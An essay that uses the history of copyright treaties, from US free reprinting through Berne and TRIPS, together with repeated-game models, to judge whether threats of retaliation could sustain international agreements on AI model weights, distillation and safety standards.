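# Reciprocity and retaliation in international AI rules, judged by the history of copyright treaties

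## What copyright treaties exchange, and what an AI agreement would exchange

Copyright gives the author of a book, or whoever has bought the right from the author, control over who may print and sell copies. Each country grants copyright under its own law, which has no force abroad. A printer in Brussels may therefore reprint a French novel and sell it without owing the author anything, unless Belgium has passed a law or signed a treaty that protects French authors.

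Many countries once chose not to protect foreign works. Section 5 of the first US copyright statute, the *Copyright Act of 1790*, left Americans free to import, reprint and sell any book that a foreigner had written or published abroad. American law excluded foreign works until 1891, as the US Supreme Court recounted in *Golan v. Holder* (2012). A country that makes this choice is usually a net importer of ideas. It uses more foreign work than foreigners use of its own, so paying foreign authors would cost it more than its own authors would earn in return.

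Almost every country now protects foreign authors, most of them through the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty of 1886 that had 164 member states by the time of the *Golan* judgment. Foreign makers of drugs, chips and software won similar protection later, sometimes after their governments had threatened trade penalties. Governments now quarrel over copying in AI. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that three US security agencies had accused the six firms of using answers from American AI models to help build their own. If threats led countries that copied foreign books and drugs to protect them, similar bargaining might produce lasting international rules for AI. That depends on what effect the threats had and how similar AI is to books.

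### Ways to protect a foreign author

Under *national treatment*, a country gives foreigners the same protection as its own citizens. The *Guide to the Berne Convention* (1978), published by WIPO, the UN agency that administers the treaty, gives the example of a Senegalese author whose book is published in Ivory Coast and then copied in France. French courts must treat the author as if the book were French.

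This gives foreigners and locals equal treatment within each country, but protection still differs between countries. A country with a weak copyright law owes foreigners only weak protection. The treaty therefore also sets minimum rights that every member must grant. According to WIPO's *Summary of the Berne Convention*, these include protection that generally lasts until 50 years after the author's death. Members may not keep another country out because they find its copyright law unsatisfactory.

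*Conditional protection* is less generous, because a country protects foreigners only if their home country adequately protects its people in return. For example, the US law of 1891 covered foreigners whose home country gave Americans copyright on "substantially the same basis as its own citizens", or belonged to a reciprocal agreement that the United States was free to join. The president decided which countries qualified. In *Proclamation 307*, President Benjamin Harrison named Belgium, France, Great Britain and Switzerland that July, so an English novel could get an American copyright but a Russian one could not.

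Harrison's test compared how a country treated Americans with how it treated its own citizens. It did not require that country to grant the same rights as the United States. Under *material reciprocity*, by contrast, foreigners get a right only if their own country's law contains an equivalent one. European Union rules on the length of copyright come close to this. EU countries protect their own authors' work for 70 years after death. If a foreign novelist's home country protects it for only 50, the novel loses its EU protection when protection ends at home, 20 years before a book by a French author who died the same year.

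The Berne Convention allows that shortening, so even a treaty built on national treatment includes some reciprocal rules. Another of these rules concerns useful objects with an artistic design, such as furniture. Van Eechoud, Metzger and colleagues (2024), in *Opinion of the European Copyright Society*, describe a test that denies copyright to such objects if their home country protects them only under design law. In *Kwantum v Vitra* (2024), a dispute over a chair by the American designers Charles and Ray Eames, the EU's Court of Justice held that a member state may not apply the test to American works on its own authority, since only the EU legislature can restrict the right. A government that wants to use reciprocity as leverage may therefore lack the legal power to do so.

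These rules can rest on two kinds of bargain, which the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished in *International Organization* (1986). *Specific reciprocity* is an exchange of equivalent favours between named partners. Britain protects French novels because France protects British ones, and either can stop if the other does. *Diffuse reciprocity* is good conduct within a group, without item-by-item accounting. Every Berne country protects a Belgian novel because Belgium is a member, and nobody checks whether Belgium and Portugal gain equally. Keohane thought specific reciprocity invites arguments about what counts as equal, while diffuse reciprocity leaves room for members to take more than they give.

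The drafters of the Berne Convention leaned towards the loose kind. They were replacing a patchwork of two-country treaties, and WIPO's guide says they wanted a "society" of states that could continue after one or more had left.

### Penalties

*Retaliation* means withdrawing a benefit, or imposing a penalty, because the other side broke or refused a rule. In copyright, a country can retaliate by reducing protection for the other country's authors. For example, a novelist from a country outside the Berne Convention that lets its printers copy Spanish books could gain Berne protection by publishing in Madrid and at home at the same time. Since 1914 the treaty has allowed Spain to reduce protection for such a novel, and the other members then don't have to protect it more than Spain does. Britain had already adopted a similar power in section 23 of its *Copyright Act, 1911*, for use against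 countries that did not give British authors "adequate protection".

Spain would be judging its own case, because the country that retaliates also decides whether the other's protection is good enough. In 1978 WIPO wrote that no government had used the Berne power, and attributed this to "diplomatic niceties". The threat may have worked so well that no government needed to carry it out, or retaliating may have been so awkward that no country feared it.

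*Linkage* ties a concession on one subject to a reward or penalty on another. A country that lets its printers pirate American novels might face a higher American tariff on its shirts. This helps when the copying country has few authors of its own, because it would lose little if other countries stopped protecting their work. The United States makes such threats mainly under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government investigate and punish foreign trade practices. Linkage also became part of the copyright treaties. The Berne Convention had no sanctions, and according to *Golan* nobody brought an enforcement action under it before 1994. That year's TRIPS agreement, which sets minimum intellectual property rules for members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), took over most of Berne's content. A member that defies a WTO ruling on these rules now risks tariffs, or the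 loss of trade benefits in an unrelated sector.

### What the parties would trade in AI

Bargaining over AI covers control of the models, safety standards, and access to markets. These three subjects differ from one another at least as much as they differ from books.

A current AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called *model weights*, which a company produces by training the model on enormous amounts of text and other data. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A foreign rival can steal the weights, for example by breaking into the company's systems or recruiting an insider, and then has a copy as good as the original.

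Some developers release *open-weight models*, publishing the weights for anyone to download. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the leading examples as models that anyone can run and modify, and reports that they have consistently trailed the most capable closed ones. Retaliation requires something to withdraw, so a government can threaten to stop the next release, but nobody can take back weights that people have already copied.

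*Distillation* does not require access to a model's weights. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes both the original technique and the looser methods the word now also covers. In the original technique, a small "student" model trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, often learning the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible answer as well as the right answer. In the looser methods, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the questions and answers, or has the strong model grade the weaker one's work during training. Many AI companies, including American ones, do some of this, and it is also a normal way of making small models.

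Stealing a model's weights is like stealing an author's manuscript, and publishing them is like inviting anyone to reprint it. Distillation is closer to reading everything an author has written and then writing a rival book in the same style. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares it to a student who attends every lecture, takes careful notes and later builds a course from them. The comparison is fair about what the student takes away, but it leaves out what American labs complain of most, customers using false accounts to get around access limits.

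Copyright has never covered what distillation takes. It protects a book's words but not its ideas, as WIPO's guide stresses. Sokhansanj finds that the other candidates in American law also fit badly. The answers cannot be copyrighted because a machine cannot be an author. Patent law fits poorly because distillation does not in itself copy a patented method. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps hidden, but any account holder can see the answers. Sokhansanj would rather have governments pursue the fraudulent accounts than create a new property right in model outputs, which could also hamper legitimate open models.

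This makes a treaty harder to write than it was for books. In 1886 the countries at Berne already had copyright laws, and could promise to extend them to one another's authors. Under national treatment on distillation, a country would give foreign companies the same protection it gives its own, so a country that gives its own companies none would owe foreign ones none. The parties would first have to agree on a minimum right, over the objections of people who oppose any such right. Theft of weights is an easier case, because laws against computer intrusion and trade secret theft already exist to build on.

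Safety standards are rules on how developers test, secure and monitor their models. IISD, a policy institute, says in its summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 that only a few jurisdictions have begun to make such practices legal requirements. Under an AI agreement, a country would restrain its own companies, accepting cost and delay, in the hope that other countries would do the same and that the risk of accidents and misuse would fall for everyone. Breaches would also be harder to detect than copyright piracy, because a pirated novel turns up in a bookshop with the printer's name on it, while a skipped safety test may leave no trace outside the company.

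Market access is permission to sell in a country or to buy from it. It can be the goal of a negotiation, but in the history of copyright, governments mainly offered it in return for concessions or threatened to withhold it. They can use it the same way in AI, either through a deal with each other or through a law that makes compliance a condition of entry. The EU's AI Act is such a law, and according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the same expert report, the European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026.

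### The claim and how to test it

The case for copying the copyright treaties runs together three questions:

1. Did imitators change because someone threatened them?
2. Did the change last?
3. Does the mechanism carry over to AI?

The economist Zorina Khan offers a serious alternative to the view that threats make countries protect foreign work. She argues that countries do so once they have work of their own worth protecting. *Copyrighting the Cultural Revolution in China and America* (Khan 2024) applies this argument to the American law of 1891 and to China, where strict enforcement arrived as Chinese films became profitable. Timing alone rarely shows which explanation is right, because a country that has started to export books is often also under pressure to stop pirating them. Cases where only one of the two causes is present are more informative. A country that gives way to a threat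 while it is still a heavy net importer of ideas is evidence that threats work, while one that becomes an exporter and protects foreign work without being threatened is evidence for Khan's explanation.

A *durable agreement* is one that countries keep following after the original threat fades or governments change. The test for durability has three parts, and an agreement can pass one part but fail another.

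*Formal adoption* means that a country has signed the treaty or passed the law, though it may do so only in part. The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989 but refused to protect older foreign works that Americans could already use freely, although the treaty required it. In response, Thailand and Russia refused to protect older American works until the United States protected theirs. Congress gave way in 1994, when WTO penalties had become possible. In *Golan*, the Court treated the prospect of penalties as having made the foreign complaints more credible, but its evidence came partly from trade officials who testified for the bill and had reason to stress the danger.

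*Enforcement in practice* means that courts, police and regulators act on the law. China adopted a copyright code in 1910 but did not enforce it. It joined the Berne Convention in 1992, but according to Khan, copying continued on a national scale because the law was not seriously enforced. *Survival* means that the rules still hold after the threats stop. It is hard to tell why they hold, because a country may keep a rule once it has authors and companies that benefit from it. In that case, the threat may have hastened the change without sustaining it.

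Of the several kinds of evidence, archival case histories come closest to showing motive, because they record what ministers and lobbyists said as they made up their minds. But each covers a single country, and people who wanted a law for their own reasons often cited a foreign threat to justify it. Counts of trade threats cover many cases and yield a success rate, though they miss cases where a country gave in to an expected threat before anyone made it. Laws that protect foreigners only if their country does the same can act as natural experiments, because many countries face the same demand at once and researchers can see which ones changed and how quickly. But there are few such laws, and they cover narrow subjects.

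Formal models identify the conditions under which a threat can hold an agreement together, but they cannot show that any real government faced those conditions. Economic studies measure how much copying benefited the copier, which helps show when a country might have stopped on its own. For AI, the only evidence is the record of disputes and talks up to December 2026. The American accusations over distillation go back only to late 2024, so the record can show adoption and some early enforcement, but it is too short to show whether rules last.

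## Models of when the threat of retaliation can hold an agreement together

No police force enforces treaties. Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, concluded that cooperation between sovereign states has to rest on self-help, meaning that each government must protect its own interests in the agreement. Governments usually do this by threatening to stop cooperating if the other side stops. Game theorists study when this threat is strong enough to sustain cooperation using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game the same players play many times, in which each gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate.

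### Two countries with equally much to lose

Suppose two countries write and read roughly the same number of books. Each year, each country either respects the other's copyrights or lets its printers copy. The table gives one country's yearly payoff in arbitrary units, and the other country faces the same numbers.

| | Other country respects | Other country copies |
|---|---|---|
| **This country respects** | 3 | 0 |
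| **This country copies** | 5 | 1 |

Each country gets more by copying, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other doesn't copy, and 1 instead of 0 if the other does. If the countries dealt with each other only once, both would copy and get 1, although both would have got 3 if neither had copied.

Repetition lets each country make its good behaviour conditional. In the simplest strategy, a country respects foreign copyright until the other side copies, and then copies for ever. A government tempted to cheat would gain 2 this year (5 instead of 3) and lose 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). Its choice depends on how much it cares about later years. Economists express this as a discount factor, *d*, the value today of one unit received next year. At *d* = 0.9, a unit next year is worth 0.9 now and a unit the year after is worth 0.81. One unit in every future year adds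 up to *d*/(1 − *d*), so cheating does not pay if

2 × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, which means *d* ≥ 0.5.

The threshold is the gain from cheating a partner who cooperates (5 − 3), divided by the difference between the payoff from copying alone and the payoff when both copy (5 − 1).

A government's discount factor also reflects the chance that it will lose power. A government that values next year at 95% of this year, and has a one in five chance of losing power before then, has a discount factor *d* of about 0.76, which is still above the threshold of 0.5. But if the other side takes three years to notice the copying, the cheater collects 5 three times before the punishment starts. The condition becomes *d*³ ≥ 0.5, so *d* must be at least 0.79, and the same government now cheats. Slow detection can therefore break an agreement even when the threatened punishment is severe and everybody believes the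 threat, which is one reason why governments argue so much about verification in AI safety.

Some rules reduce the gain from cheating whether or not anyone can prove it. Kranz (2025), in *Tradeable Import Certificates*, modelled a scheme in which firms may import only as much as their country's exporters have earned certificates for. If a trading partner secretly subsidises its factories, imports from that country rise, importers bid up the price of certificates, and the higher price works like a tariff. In the simplest version of the model, each unit of hidden production subsidy raises the certificate price by one unit. The scheme works because customs officers can count imports, but nobody has a similar count of how much a foreign company has copied.

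Copying for ever is also a harsher punishment than most governments would want. A milder strategy, tit for tat, is to copy for one year in reply and then forgive. A country that cheats once then gains an extra 2 this year, but gets 0 instead of 3 next year while it makes amends. That deters cheating only if *d* is at least 2/3, so a milder punishment works only if governments are more patient. Tit for tat also works badly when governments make mistakes. If one country wrongly believes the other has cheated and copies in reply, the two end up taking turns to copy, and each averages 2.5 a year instead of 3.

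These are weaknesses of specific reciprocity, which Keohane thought trade institutions had found ways to combine with diffuse reciprocity. Under the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, governments bargained over tariffs item by item, and a tariff cut agreed with one member then generally applied to all members. The Berne Convention combines national treatment and reciprocity in a similar way.

Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two very patient countries that both expect the other to copy will go on copying, because neither gains by being the only one to stop. Long horizons may even make a deal harder to reach, because a government that cares a great deal about the future has more reason to hold out for better terms, as well as more reason to keep its word once it agrees. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010) raised the effect of long horizons on cooperation as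 a puzzle in *Reciprocity in International Relations*.

There is some evidence that states behave reciprocally. Earlier studies had detected reciprocity between only a few pairs of countries, but *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* (2018), which used a much larger record of how states treated one another, reports it between many pairs. This is good support for the general assumption that governments respond to each other in kind, but it only weakly supports claims about copyright, where the two sides often have very different amounts to lose.

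### When one country prefers mutual copying

Now suppose one of the two countries is a net importer of ideas. It gets 1 a year if both countries respect copyright and 2 a year if both copy, because cheap reprints are worth more to it than the little its own authors earn abroad. If it copies and the other country retaliates by copying its works, it gets 2 a year instead of 1, so the threat cannot deter it at any discount factor. A more patient government values the punishment more, because it gives more weight to future years.

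Britain's offer in 1838 to exchange copyright protection with other countries held little attraction for a country that reprinted many British books and sold few of its own in London. *Asymmetry in the TRIPS Game* (2003) describes the modern costs of giving up copying. Consumers pay more once shops can sell only authorised goods, and factories that made unlicensed medicines, farm chemicals or discs close. The article calls the temptation to go on copying "wholly rational", and criticises industrialised countries for presenting TRIPS as a cooperative game.

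To change the importer's mind, the other country has to use a penalty outside copyright. If it threatens a tariff that costs the importer *s* a year, copying is worth 2 − *s*, and respecting copyright is worth 1. To stop a country that is already copying, a tariff that starts at once must therefore cost it more than 1 a year. A country that has signed and is thinking of cheating could copy for some years before the tariff starts. If the tariff starts *k* years after the copying begins, it must cost at least 1/*d*ᵏ a year. With *d* = 0.8, a one-year delay raises the minimum to 1.25, and a three-year delay raises it to 1.95.

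The importer can also come to prefer an agreement without being threatened, if its own authors start to sell abroad. Suppose they would earn an extra *e* a year when both countries respect copyright, and lose it when both copy. Mutual respect is now worth 1 + *e* to the importer, while mutual copying is still worth 2. Once *e* passes 1, the importer prefers an agreement to mutual copying, and the ordinary threat to copy back starts to work, provided the government is patient enough. This is Khan's explanation of why countries protect foreign work, restated in the model's terms.

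A country that signs because of *s* has a reason to go back to copying as soon as the tariff threat loses force. It also has a reason to sign and then do little, since signing costs nothing and enforcement costs 1 a year, so a sanction meant to secure enforcement has to be tied to enforcement. A country for which *e* has passed 1 will keep the agreement after the tariff threat has gone. Threats could therefore produce a durable agreement in a country that was still a heavy importer when it signed, if they hold for long enough for its own industry to grow. The model does not determine how long that takes, or whether protecting foreigners early speeds up or slows that growth.

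In a gentler form of linkage, an exporter that gains 3 a year from having its books respected offers the importer a trade concession worth 1.5, which leaves both sides better off. The importer then risks losing the concession if it cheats. This is politically difficult because the exporter's government has to make some domestic industry bear the cost of the concession.

### Where the importer's payoffs come from

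The payoffs of 1 and 2 are assumptions. In *International Protection of Intellectual Property*, Grossman and Lai (2004) derived the imbalance from a model of innovation and patents. In the model, two countries trade with each other and keep inventing things. The North has a larger market and a greater capacity to innovate than the South. Each government decides how strongly to protect inventions.

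Longer patents make a country's own consumers pay monopoly prices for longer, but they also encourage inventors everywhere. Much of the benefit goes abroad, as profits to foreign firms and new products for foreign consumers. A government that counts only its own citizens will therefore choose shorter patents than would be best for the two countries together. Both the North and the South make this calculation, but the South chooses shorter patents because its small market adds little to the worldwide incentive to invent and most of the profits leave the country.

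Grossman and Lai also found that identical patent laws in the two countries are neither necessary nor sufficient for efficiency. Inventors respond to the total reward from both markets. Suppose a patent earns 20 a year in the North and 10 a year in the South. Ignoring discounting, a 20-year patent in both countries pays the inventor 600 in total. A 25-year patent in the North and a 10-year patent in the South also pays 600. Inventors have the same incentive in both cases, but the South pays 200 in the first and 100 in the second. A demand that the South match the North's law is thus largely a demand for money, and enforcing it takes a bigger threat than enforcing a modest minimum.

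*Would global patent protection be too weak without international coordination?* extends the model to include trade barriers and governments that favour their own firms over their consumers. It concludes that protection would still very likely be too weak without coordination, although such favouritism might be expected to push it too high. That is a reason for some kind of treaty, but it leaves open how the countries should divide the cost, which is what threats are mostly about.

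The models also assume that inventors would invent less if they earned less, which is truer of some industries than others. If companies would build the same AI models even when rivals copied them, copying would reduce the North's profits but have little effect on innovation worldwide.

### Sykes's limited case for threats

The economic models assume that someone will enforce agreements. The legal scholar Sykes (1992), in *Constructive unilateral threats in international commercial relations*, asked what should happen when nobody does. At the time, a country that lost a GATT dispute could block the ruling, and GATT had authorised sanctions only once. Sykes used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to defend American threats under Section 301.

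The case for retaliation is strongest where a country has broken a promise. If everybody knows that large countries will punish breaches, governments' promises are worth more, and governments will make more of them. Sykes thought that even small countries, which cannot punish anyone much, would benefit. He compared them to customers of a shop that can repossess goods sold on credit. The customers have no similar power over the shop, but without repossession it would charge more or refuse credit.

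The punishment should be about as large as the harm. In the simplest model, heavier penalties deter better, but trade agreements let a government withdraw a concession that has become too painful if it accepts an equivalent loss in return. Governments sign more readily when they have this option, and a threat of massive retaliation would remove it.

Most American complaints about foreign copying in that period fell outside this argument, because the countries concerned had not promised to protect American work. For these complaints, Sykes made what the article's title calls a "limited case" for threats. Threats could make sense against a country that had just raised a new trade barrier or was exploiting a vague clause in an agreement, and against developing countries that kept high barriers while enjoying special low American tariffs. Washington could present withdrawing those low tariffs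 as ending a favour, which made it easier for a foreign minister to give way without looking weak.

Sykes advised against threats over long-standing practices, because a country that gives up an old barrier for nothing has less to trade in the next negotiation and so will resist. He also advised against threats after a negotiation had failed to win the same concession, since the failure showed how much the concession would hurt the other government. If a country has always copied foreign books or drugs, its copying is a long-standing practice, and on these criteria the case for threatening it depends mainly on whether it already receives favours that the other side can take away.

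Threats also work better when they come from a large market, which can hurt a small exporter that has nowhere else to sell. Retaliation by a small country mostly raises prices for its own consumers. Sykes considered threats against Japan "quite risky" because Japan could retaliate, and that risk is greater for an American threat against China today. He accepted that theory could not settle whether threats do more good than harm, and a tentative count of Section 301 cases up to 1990 suggested to him that most targets gave way at least partly.

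### Threats that cost the sender, offend the target or hit the wrong people

In the model of the net importer, the tariff costs the sender nothing, but real tariffs raise prices at home and annoy the firms that buy the imports. Suppose compliance would be worth 2 a year to the sender, the tariff costs it 1 a year, and *d* is 0.8. Carrying out the threat is then worthwhile if the target will give in within four years, but not if it will hold out for five. A target that can convince the sender it will hold out that long can therefore ignore the threat. Sykes proposed choosing sanctions that cost the sender little for the damage they do, and having officials commit themselves in public so that backing down would embarrass them.

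Public threats create a second problem, because giving in to them is also embarrassing. If appearing to surrender would do a government political damage equal to 0.5 a year, the tariff in the importer's case has to cost it more than 1.5 a year instead of 1. Publicity therefore makes the sender's threat believable but also makes the target more stubborn, especially when the target thinks the demand is illegitimate. Sykes noted that the United States had long-standing barriers of its own, so a foreign government could usually answer an American complaint with a complaint in return. Many governments objected to Section 301 itself and asked Washington to abolish it during the trade talks that led to the WTO.

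Threats can also discourage later agreements. If a country accepts a bargain and its partner then demands more under threat of a tariff, the country learns that its partner's concessions are temporary and will offer less for the next agreement. A country that wins one dispute by making threats may also lose more than it gained if other governments are watching. Models with only two players and one subject leave out these effects.

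The political scientist Joanne Gowa made a deeper objection in a review of Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, published in the same issue of *International Organization* as Keohane's article. Axelrod's book had made the repeated prisoner's dilemma popular, and he thought states could learn from the game. Gowa replied that relations between states are less lawless than those in the game, that states are less purely selfish than its players, and that treating each state as a single player hides its internal politics.

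This matters a good deal for copying, because ministers do not personally receive the importer's payoff of 1 or 2. Cheap reprints bring large gains to a few printers, who will lobby hard for them, and small gains to many readers, who will not. A retaliatory tariff on the country's shirts gives its shirtmakers a reason to lobby against the printers. If the shirtmakers have influence with the government, the tariff may succeed even though it costs the country as a whole less than 1 a year. A tariff that costs far more may fail if it falls on people ministers can ignore. The model's payoffs are best read as political gains and losses to whoever decides, as Sykes defined them. This reading answers Gowa's objection, but the model then predicts much less, because nobody can measure those payoffs in advance.

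### Copies that nobody can take back

If a country starts to respect copyright, its pirate printers can stop, its shops gradually run out of pirated books, and buyers return to the authorised edition. Publishing model weights can't be reversed in this way, because anyone who has downloaded them keeps them.

In the example of two equal countries, cheating brings 5 in the first year and 1 a year afterwards. If the cheater also keeps a benefit worth *r* a year from what it took, which no retaliation can remove, the agreement holds only when *d* ≥ 2/(4 − *r*). The threshold is 0.5 with *r* = 0, as before, and 0.67 with *r* = 1. With *r* = 2, the benefit fully offsets the yearly loss from retaliation and the threshold reaches 1. Every government would then cheat, since every real government discounts the future at least a little.

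The benefit may fade as newer models appear. If it halves every year, a cheater that starts with *r* = 2 has 1 the next year, then 0.5, and so on, and the threshold falls from 1 back to 0.67. The threat to withhold the next model is therefore strongest when models improve quickly and weakest when a stolen or published model stays useful for years.

Irreversible release also makes an agreement depend on its least reliable member. When one country lets its printers copy books, authors lose mainly that country's market, but when one country lets its companies publish model weights that the others meant to restrict, the weights are available everywhere. If each of ten countries independently has a 95% chance of keeping its promise in a given year, the chance that all ten keep it is about 60%. Retaliating against a country that breaks its promise might deter later breaches, but it cannot undo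 the release. Governments that want to keep something secret therefore have to rely more on preventing its release than on punishing it.

### When a short lead is worth a great deal

In the standard game, cheating for a year brings 5. If a year's lead in AI brought 20, through military advantage or control of a new industry, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to (20 − 3)/(20 − 1), or 0.89. The government with the one in five chance of losing power, which would have kept the agreement at the original threshold, would now cheat.

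Cheating might also give a country a lead that puts it beyond retaliation. Let *q* be the chance that one year of cheating puts a country far enough ahead to keep collecting 5 a year whatever the others do. The threshold is then 1/(2 × (1 − *q*)). A one in four chance of a permanent lead raises it to 0.67, and an even chance raises it to 1, where no threat of later punishment can hold the agreement together.

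The threat of retaliation can also fail in a race with a known finish. Both sides cheat in the last year because there is no later year in which to punish them. Since each side expects this, neither can encourage cooperation in the year before by promising to cooperate in the last year. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the agreement fails from the start. Sykes pointed out that cooperation can still last until the end comes close if each side thinks the other might honour the deal. An agreement on AI could therefore hold while the decisive stage looks distant, and weaken as governments come to think it is near.

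Fear of being cheated can destroy an agreement even between governments that have no wish to cheat. Suppose *d* = 0.8 and a government does not know whether its partner is honest or will cheat from the first day. With an honest partner, cooperating is worth 6 more in total than cheating. With a dishonest one, cooperating is worth 1 less, because the government gets 0 instead of 1 in the first year before it replies in kind. It should cooperate if it thinks the chance that its partner is honest is at least one in seven. If it would get −20 instead of 0 in a year of falling behind, the possible loss rises from 1 to 21, and it needs to be 78% sure that its partner is honest.

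Dividing the agreement into small steps lowers both the temptation to cheat and the fear of being cheated. Two governments could each delay a new model by a few weeks, check that the other has done the same, and only then agree on a longer delay. A government that cheats at any step gains a few weeks, and the other loses no more than that. This works only if each side can check the other before a lead gained by cheating matters.

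## Case history: how the United States moved from free reprinting to protecting foreign authors

For most of the nineteenth century the United States was a large net importer of ideas. In 1820 the publisher Samuel Goodrich estimated that about 70% of American book manufacture drew on British authors (Wilf, 2011, *Copyright and Social Movements in Late Nineteenth-Century America*). From 1837 Congress repeatedly rejected proposals to protect foreign authors, until it accepted one in 1891.

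### Who gained from free reprinting

The act of 1790, reproduced in *Copyright Enactments Prior to the 1909 Act*, gave copyright only to American citizens and residents, so an English novelist living in London could not claim it without moving to the United States. Congress kept this rule when it revised the law in 1831 and 1870.

Free reprinting gave readers cheap books and gave typesetters, printers and binders work. Some Americans also defended it on principle. The journalist William Leggett wanted to abolish copyright because he thought language was "the common property of all mankind".

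Foreign authors lost American royalties, but most could still earn a living from copyright at home. Spoo (2017) points out in *Courtesy Paratexts* that Americans could therefore keep reprinting British books without the supply running out. American authors had more reason to complain, because a publisher choosing between an unknown American novel and a popular English one owed royalties only on the American one. Khan has tried to measure how much this hurt them.

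Reprinting was also risky for the publishers. If a New York firm paid to print and advertise a new English novel, a Philadelphia firm could bring out a rival edition within days and profit from the same advertising. By about 1850 the leading houses had an informal code to avoid this, known as the *courtesy of the trade*.

### Copyright without a law

Under the code, the first publisher to announce an American edition of a foreign book had the sole claim to it. Announcements were easy to make and hard to rank, so publishers who wanted a stronger claim came to need an agreement with the author or had to buy advance sheets, which were early proofs sent from London. A publisher that had paid for and published an author's book could also expect first refusal of the next one. Harper and Brothers, a dominant New York firm, planned to publish Thomas Hardy's *The Return of the Native* in 1878 but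 withdrew after Henry Holt reminded them that he was Hardy's American publisher.

A federal court had held in 1865 that courtesy claims were not property, so the publishers had to punish offenders themselves. They usually started with a polite letter. If that failed, they denounced the offender in the trade press, and then they cut prices. When T. L. McElrath published an unauthorised edition of Dickens's *Hard Times* in 1854, the Harpers brought out their own at half his price, which reportedly ruined him. The harshest penalty was to reprint the offender's own foreign authors. The Harpers did this to the Boston firm of Fields, Osgood in 1870 by issuing an edition of Tennyson, whom the firm and its predecessors had published for almost thirty years. Other publishers then issued their own editions of Tennyson, and the punishment did as much damage as the unrestrained competition that the code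 was meant to prevent.

About ten large firms followed the code in the 1870s. They dealt with one another year after year, and each published foreign authors whose books the others could reprint in retaliation. Under these conditions, the repeated-game model predicts that retaliation can sustain cooperation without a court.

Some foreign authors gained too. The Harpers paid Dickens £1,000 for the magazine rights to *A Tale of Two Cities*, or roughly $113,000 in 2014 money by Spoo's figures. But Dickens was exceptional, and a publisher estimated in 1876 that payments for advance sheets averaged between £25 and £100. Spoo reports that scholars disagree about how well authors did in general. The legal scholar Stephen Breyer thought that many English writers earned more from American advance proofs than from royalties at home, while the economist Stan Liebowitz concluded that they received either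 nothing or less than copyright would have brought them.

Trade courtesy gave the big American houses much of what a copyright law would have given them, and on better terms. *How the United States Stopped Being a Pirate Nation* (Rothchild, 2018) identifies publishers as the main opponents of copyright for foreigners from the 1830s onwards. They did not want to pay British authors negotiated royalties, and they feared even more that British publishers would enter the American market.

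### The treaty of 1853 and the men who offered to pass it

Senator Henry Clay introduced the first bill in 1837. It would have protected British and French authors if an American edition was manufactured within a month of publication abroad. The bill failed, and so did later ones.

The supporters of copyright then tried a treaty, which needed the approval of the Senate but not of the House of Representatives. *Authors, Publishers and Politicians* (Barnes, 1974) reconstructs the attempt from diplomatic and family papers. One promoter was the novelist Edward Bulwer Lytton, who hoped that American copyright would make him rich. His brother Henry was the British minister in Washington, and his son Robert was an unpaid attaché there. Robert was discouraging at first. He said that America had many readers and very few writers, and that no politician would risk his popularity by proposing to make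 books more expensive.

He changed his mind in 1851, after a group of Washington lobbyists approached the British legation about a different measure, a trade bill for Canada. The group, which called itself the Organization, offered to get the bill through Congress for £20,000, with 20 or 30% in advance. John Crampton, who was running the legation, reported that the group also threatened to block the bill if Britain refused to pay. Crampton asked a powerful member of Congress who could manage the bill, and the member named the man behind the offer. Barnes identifies the member as Senator Stephen Douglas and believes that the head of the Organization was Joseph Knox Walker, a nephew of former President Polk who was also helping to run Douglas's presidential campaign.

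Robert Lytton told his father that ten or twelve thousand pounds might be enough "to buy the American Congress" for copyright. A group of British authors and publishers raised money for a secret lobby. The American secretary of state signed a copyright treaty with Crampton in February 1853, but the Senate never ratified it.

Barnes blames lobbyists and pressure groups for the repeated failures. His documents are excellent evidence of what the British thought they were buying, but weaker evidence that the Organization could have delivered it. Crampton had heard about its power from its own agents and from a politician whose campaign its leader was managing, all of whom had reason to exaggerate. Members kept its workings secret, so Barnes had to infer who most of them were. Before Robert Lytton had heard of the Organization, he gave a different reason, that voters liked cheap books, and this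 could explain the Senate's inaction just as well. The diplomats' letters do not show how senators would have voted without paid lobbying.

### When Britain stopped protecting American authors

In 1854, while the treaty was still before the Senate, the House of Lords, then the highest British court, decided in *Jefferys v. Boosey* that a foreigner had no British copyright without being in the country when the work came out. The decision gave American authors a strong reason to want the treaty. Until then, British publishers had paid for the works of well-known Americans because they believed they could secure a copyright by publishing in Britain first, although lower courts had disagreed about whether these copyrights were valid. Richard Bentley, the largest of these publishers, had paid £19,095 to six American authors, about two-thirds of it to the novelist James Fenimore Cooper.

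British reprinters took advantage immediately. Seven editions of *The Lamplighter*, by the American novelist Maria Cummins, appeared in Britain. Bentley had promised the historian William Prescott £1,000 a volume for a history of Philip II of Spain, but the contract was now void. Bentley offered to pay Prescott's travelling expenses to London for publication day, but Prescott was old and losing his sight, and did not go. The most he could then get from Bentley was £125 a volume.

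The judges were interpreting a statute and had no wish to punish the United States, but their ruling affected American authors as if Britain had retaliated in kind. Bulwer Lytton had wondered whether some reprinting of American books would make Americans take copyright seriously. If it did, the effect was very slow, since Congress waited another 37 years. The model predicts this slow response from a heavy net importer, because the ruling hurt a few authors while free reprinting benefited publishers, printers and readers all over the country. This is only one case, however, and the Civil War would have delayed a copyright law whatever British judges had decided.

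### Cheap reprints break up the code

In the 1870s and 1880s new American firms began to sell foreign novels in flimsy editions, sometimes for as little as ten cents. George Munro's Seaside Library was one of the best known. These firms ignored trade courtesy and seldom paid authors. The established houses could not punish them in the old ways, because the new firms had no long relationships with foreign authors to attack, and undercutting their already low prices was expensive.

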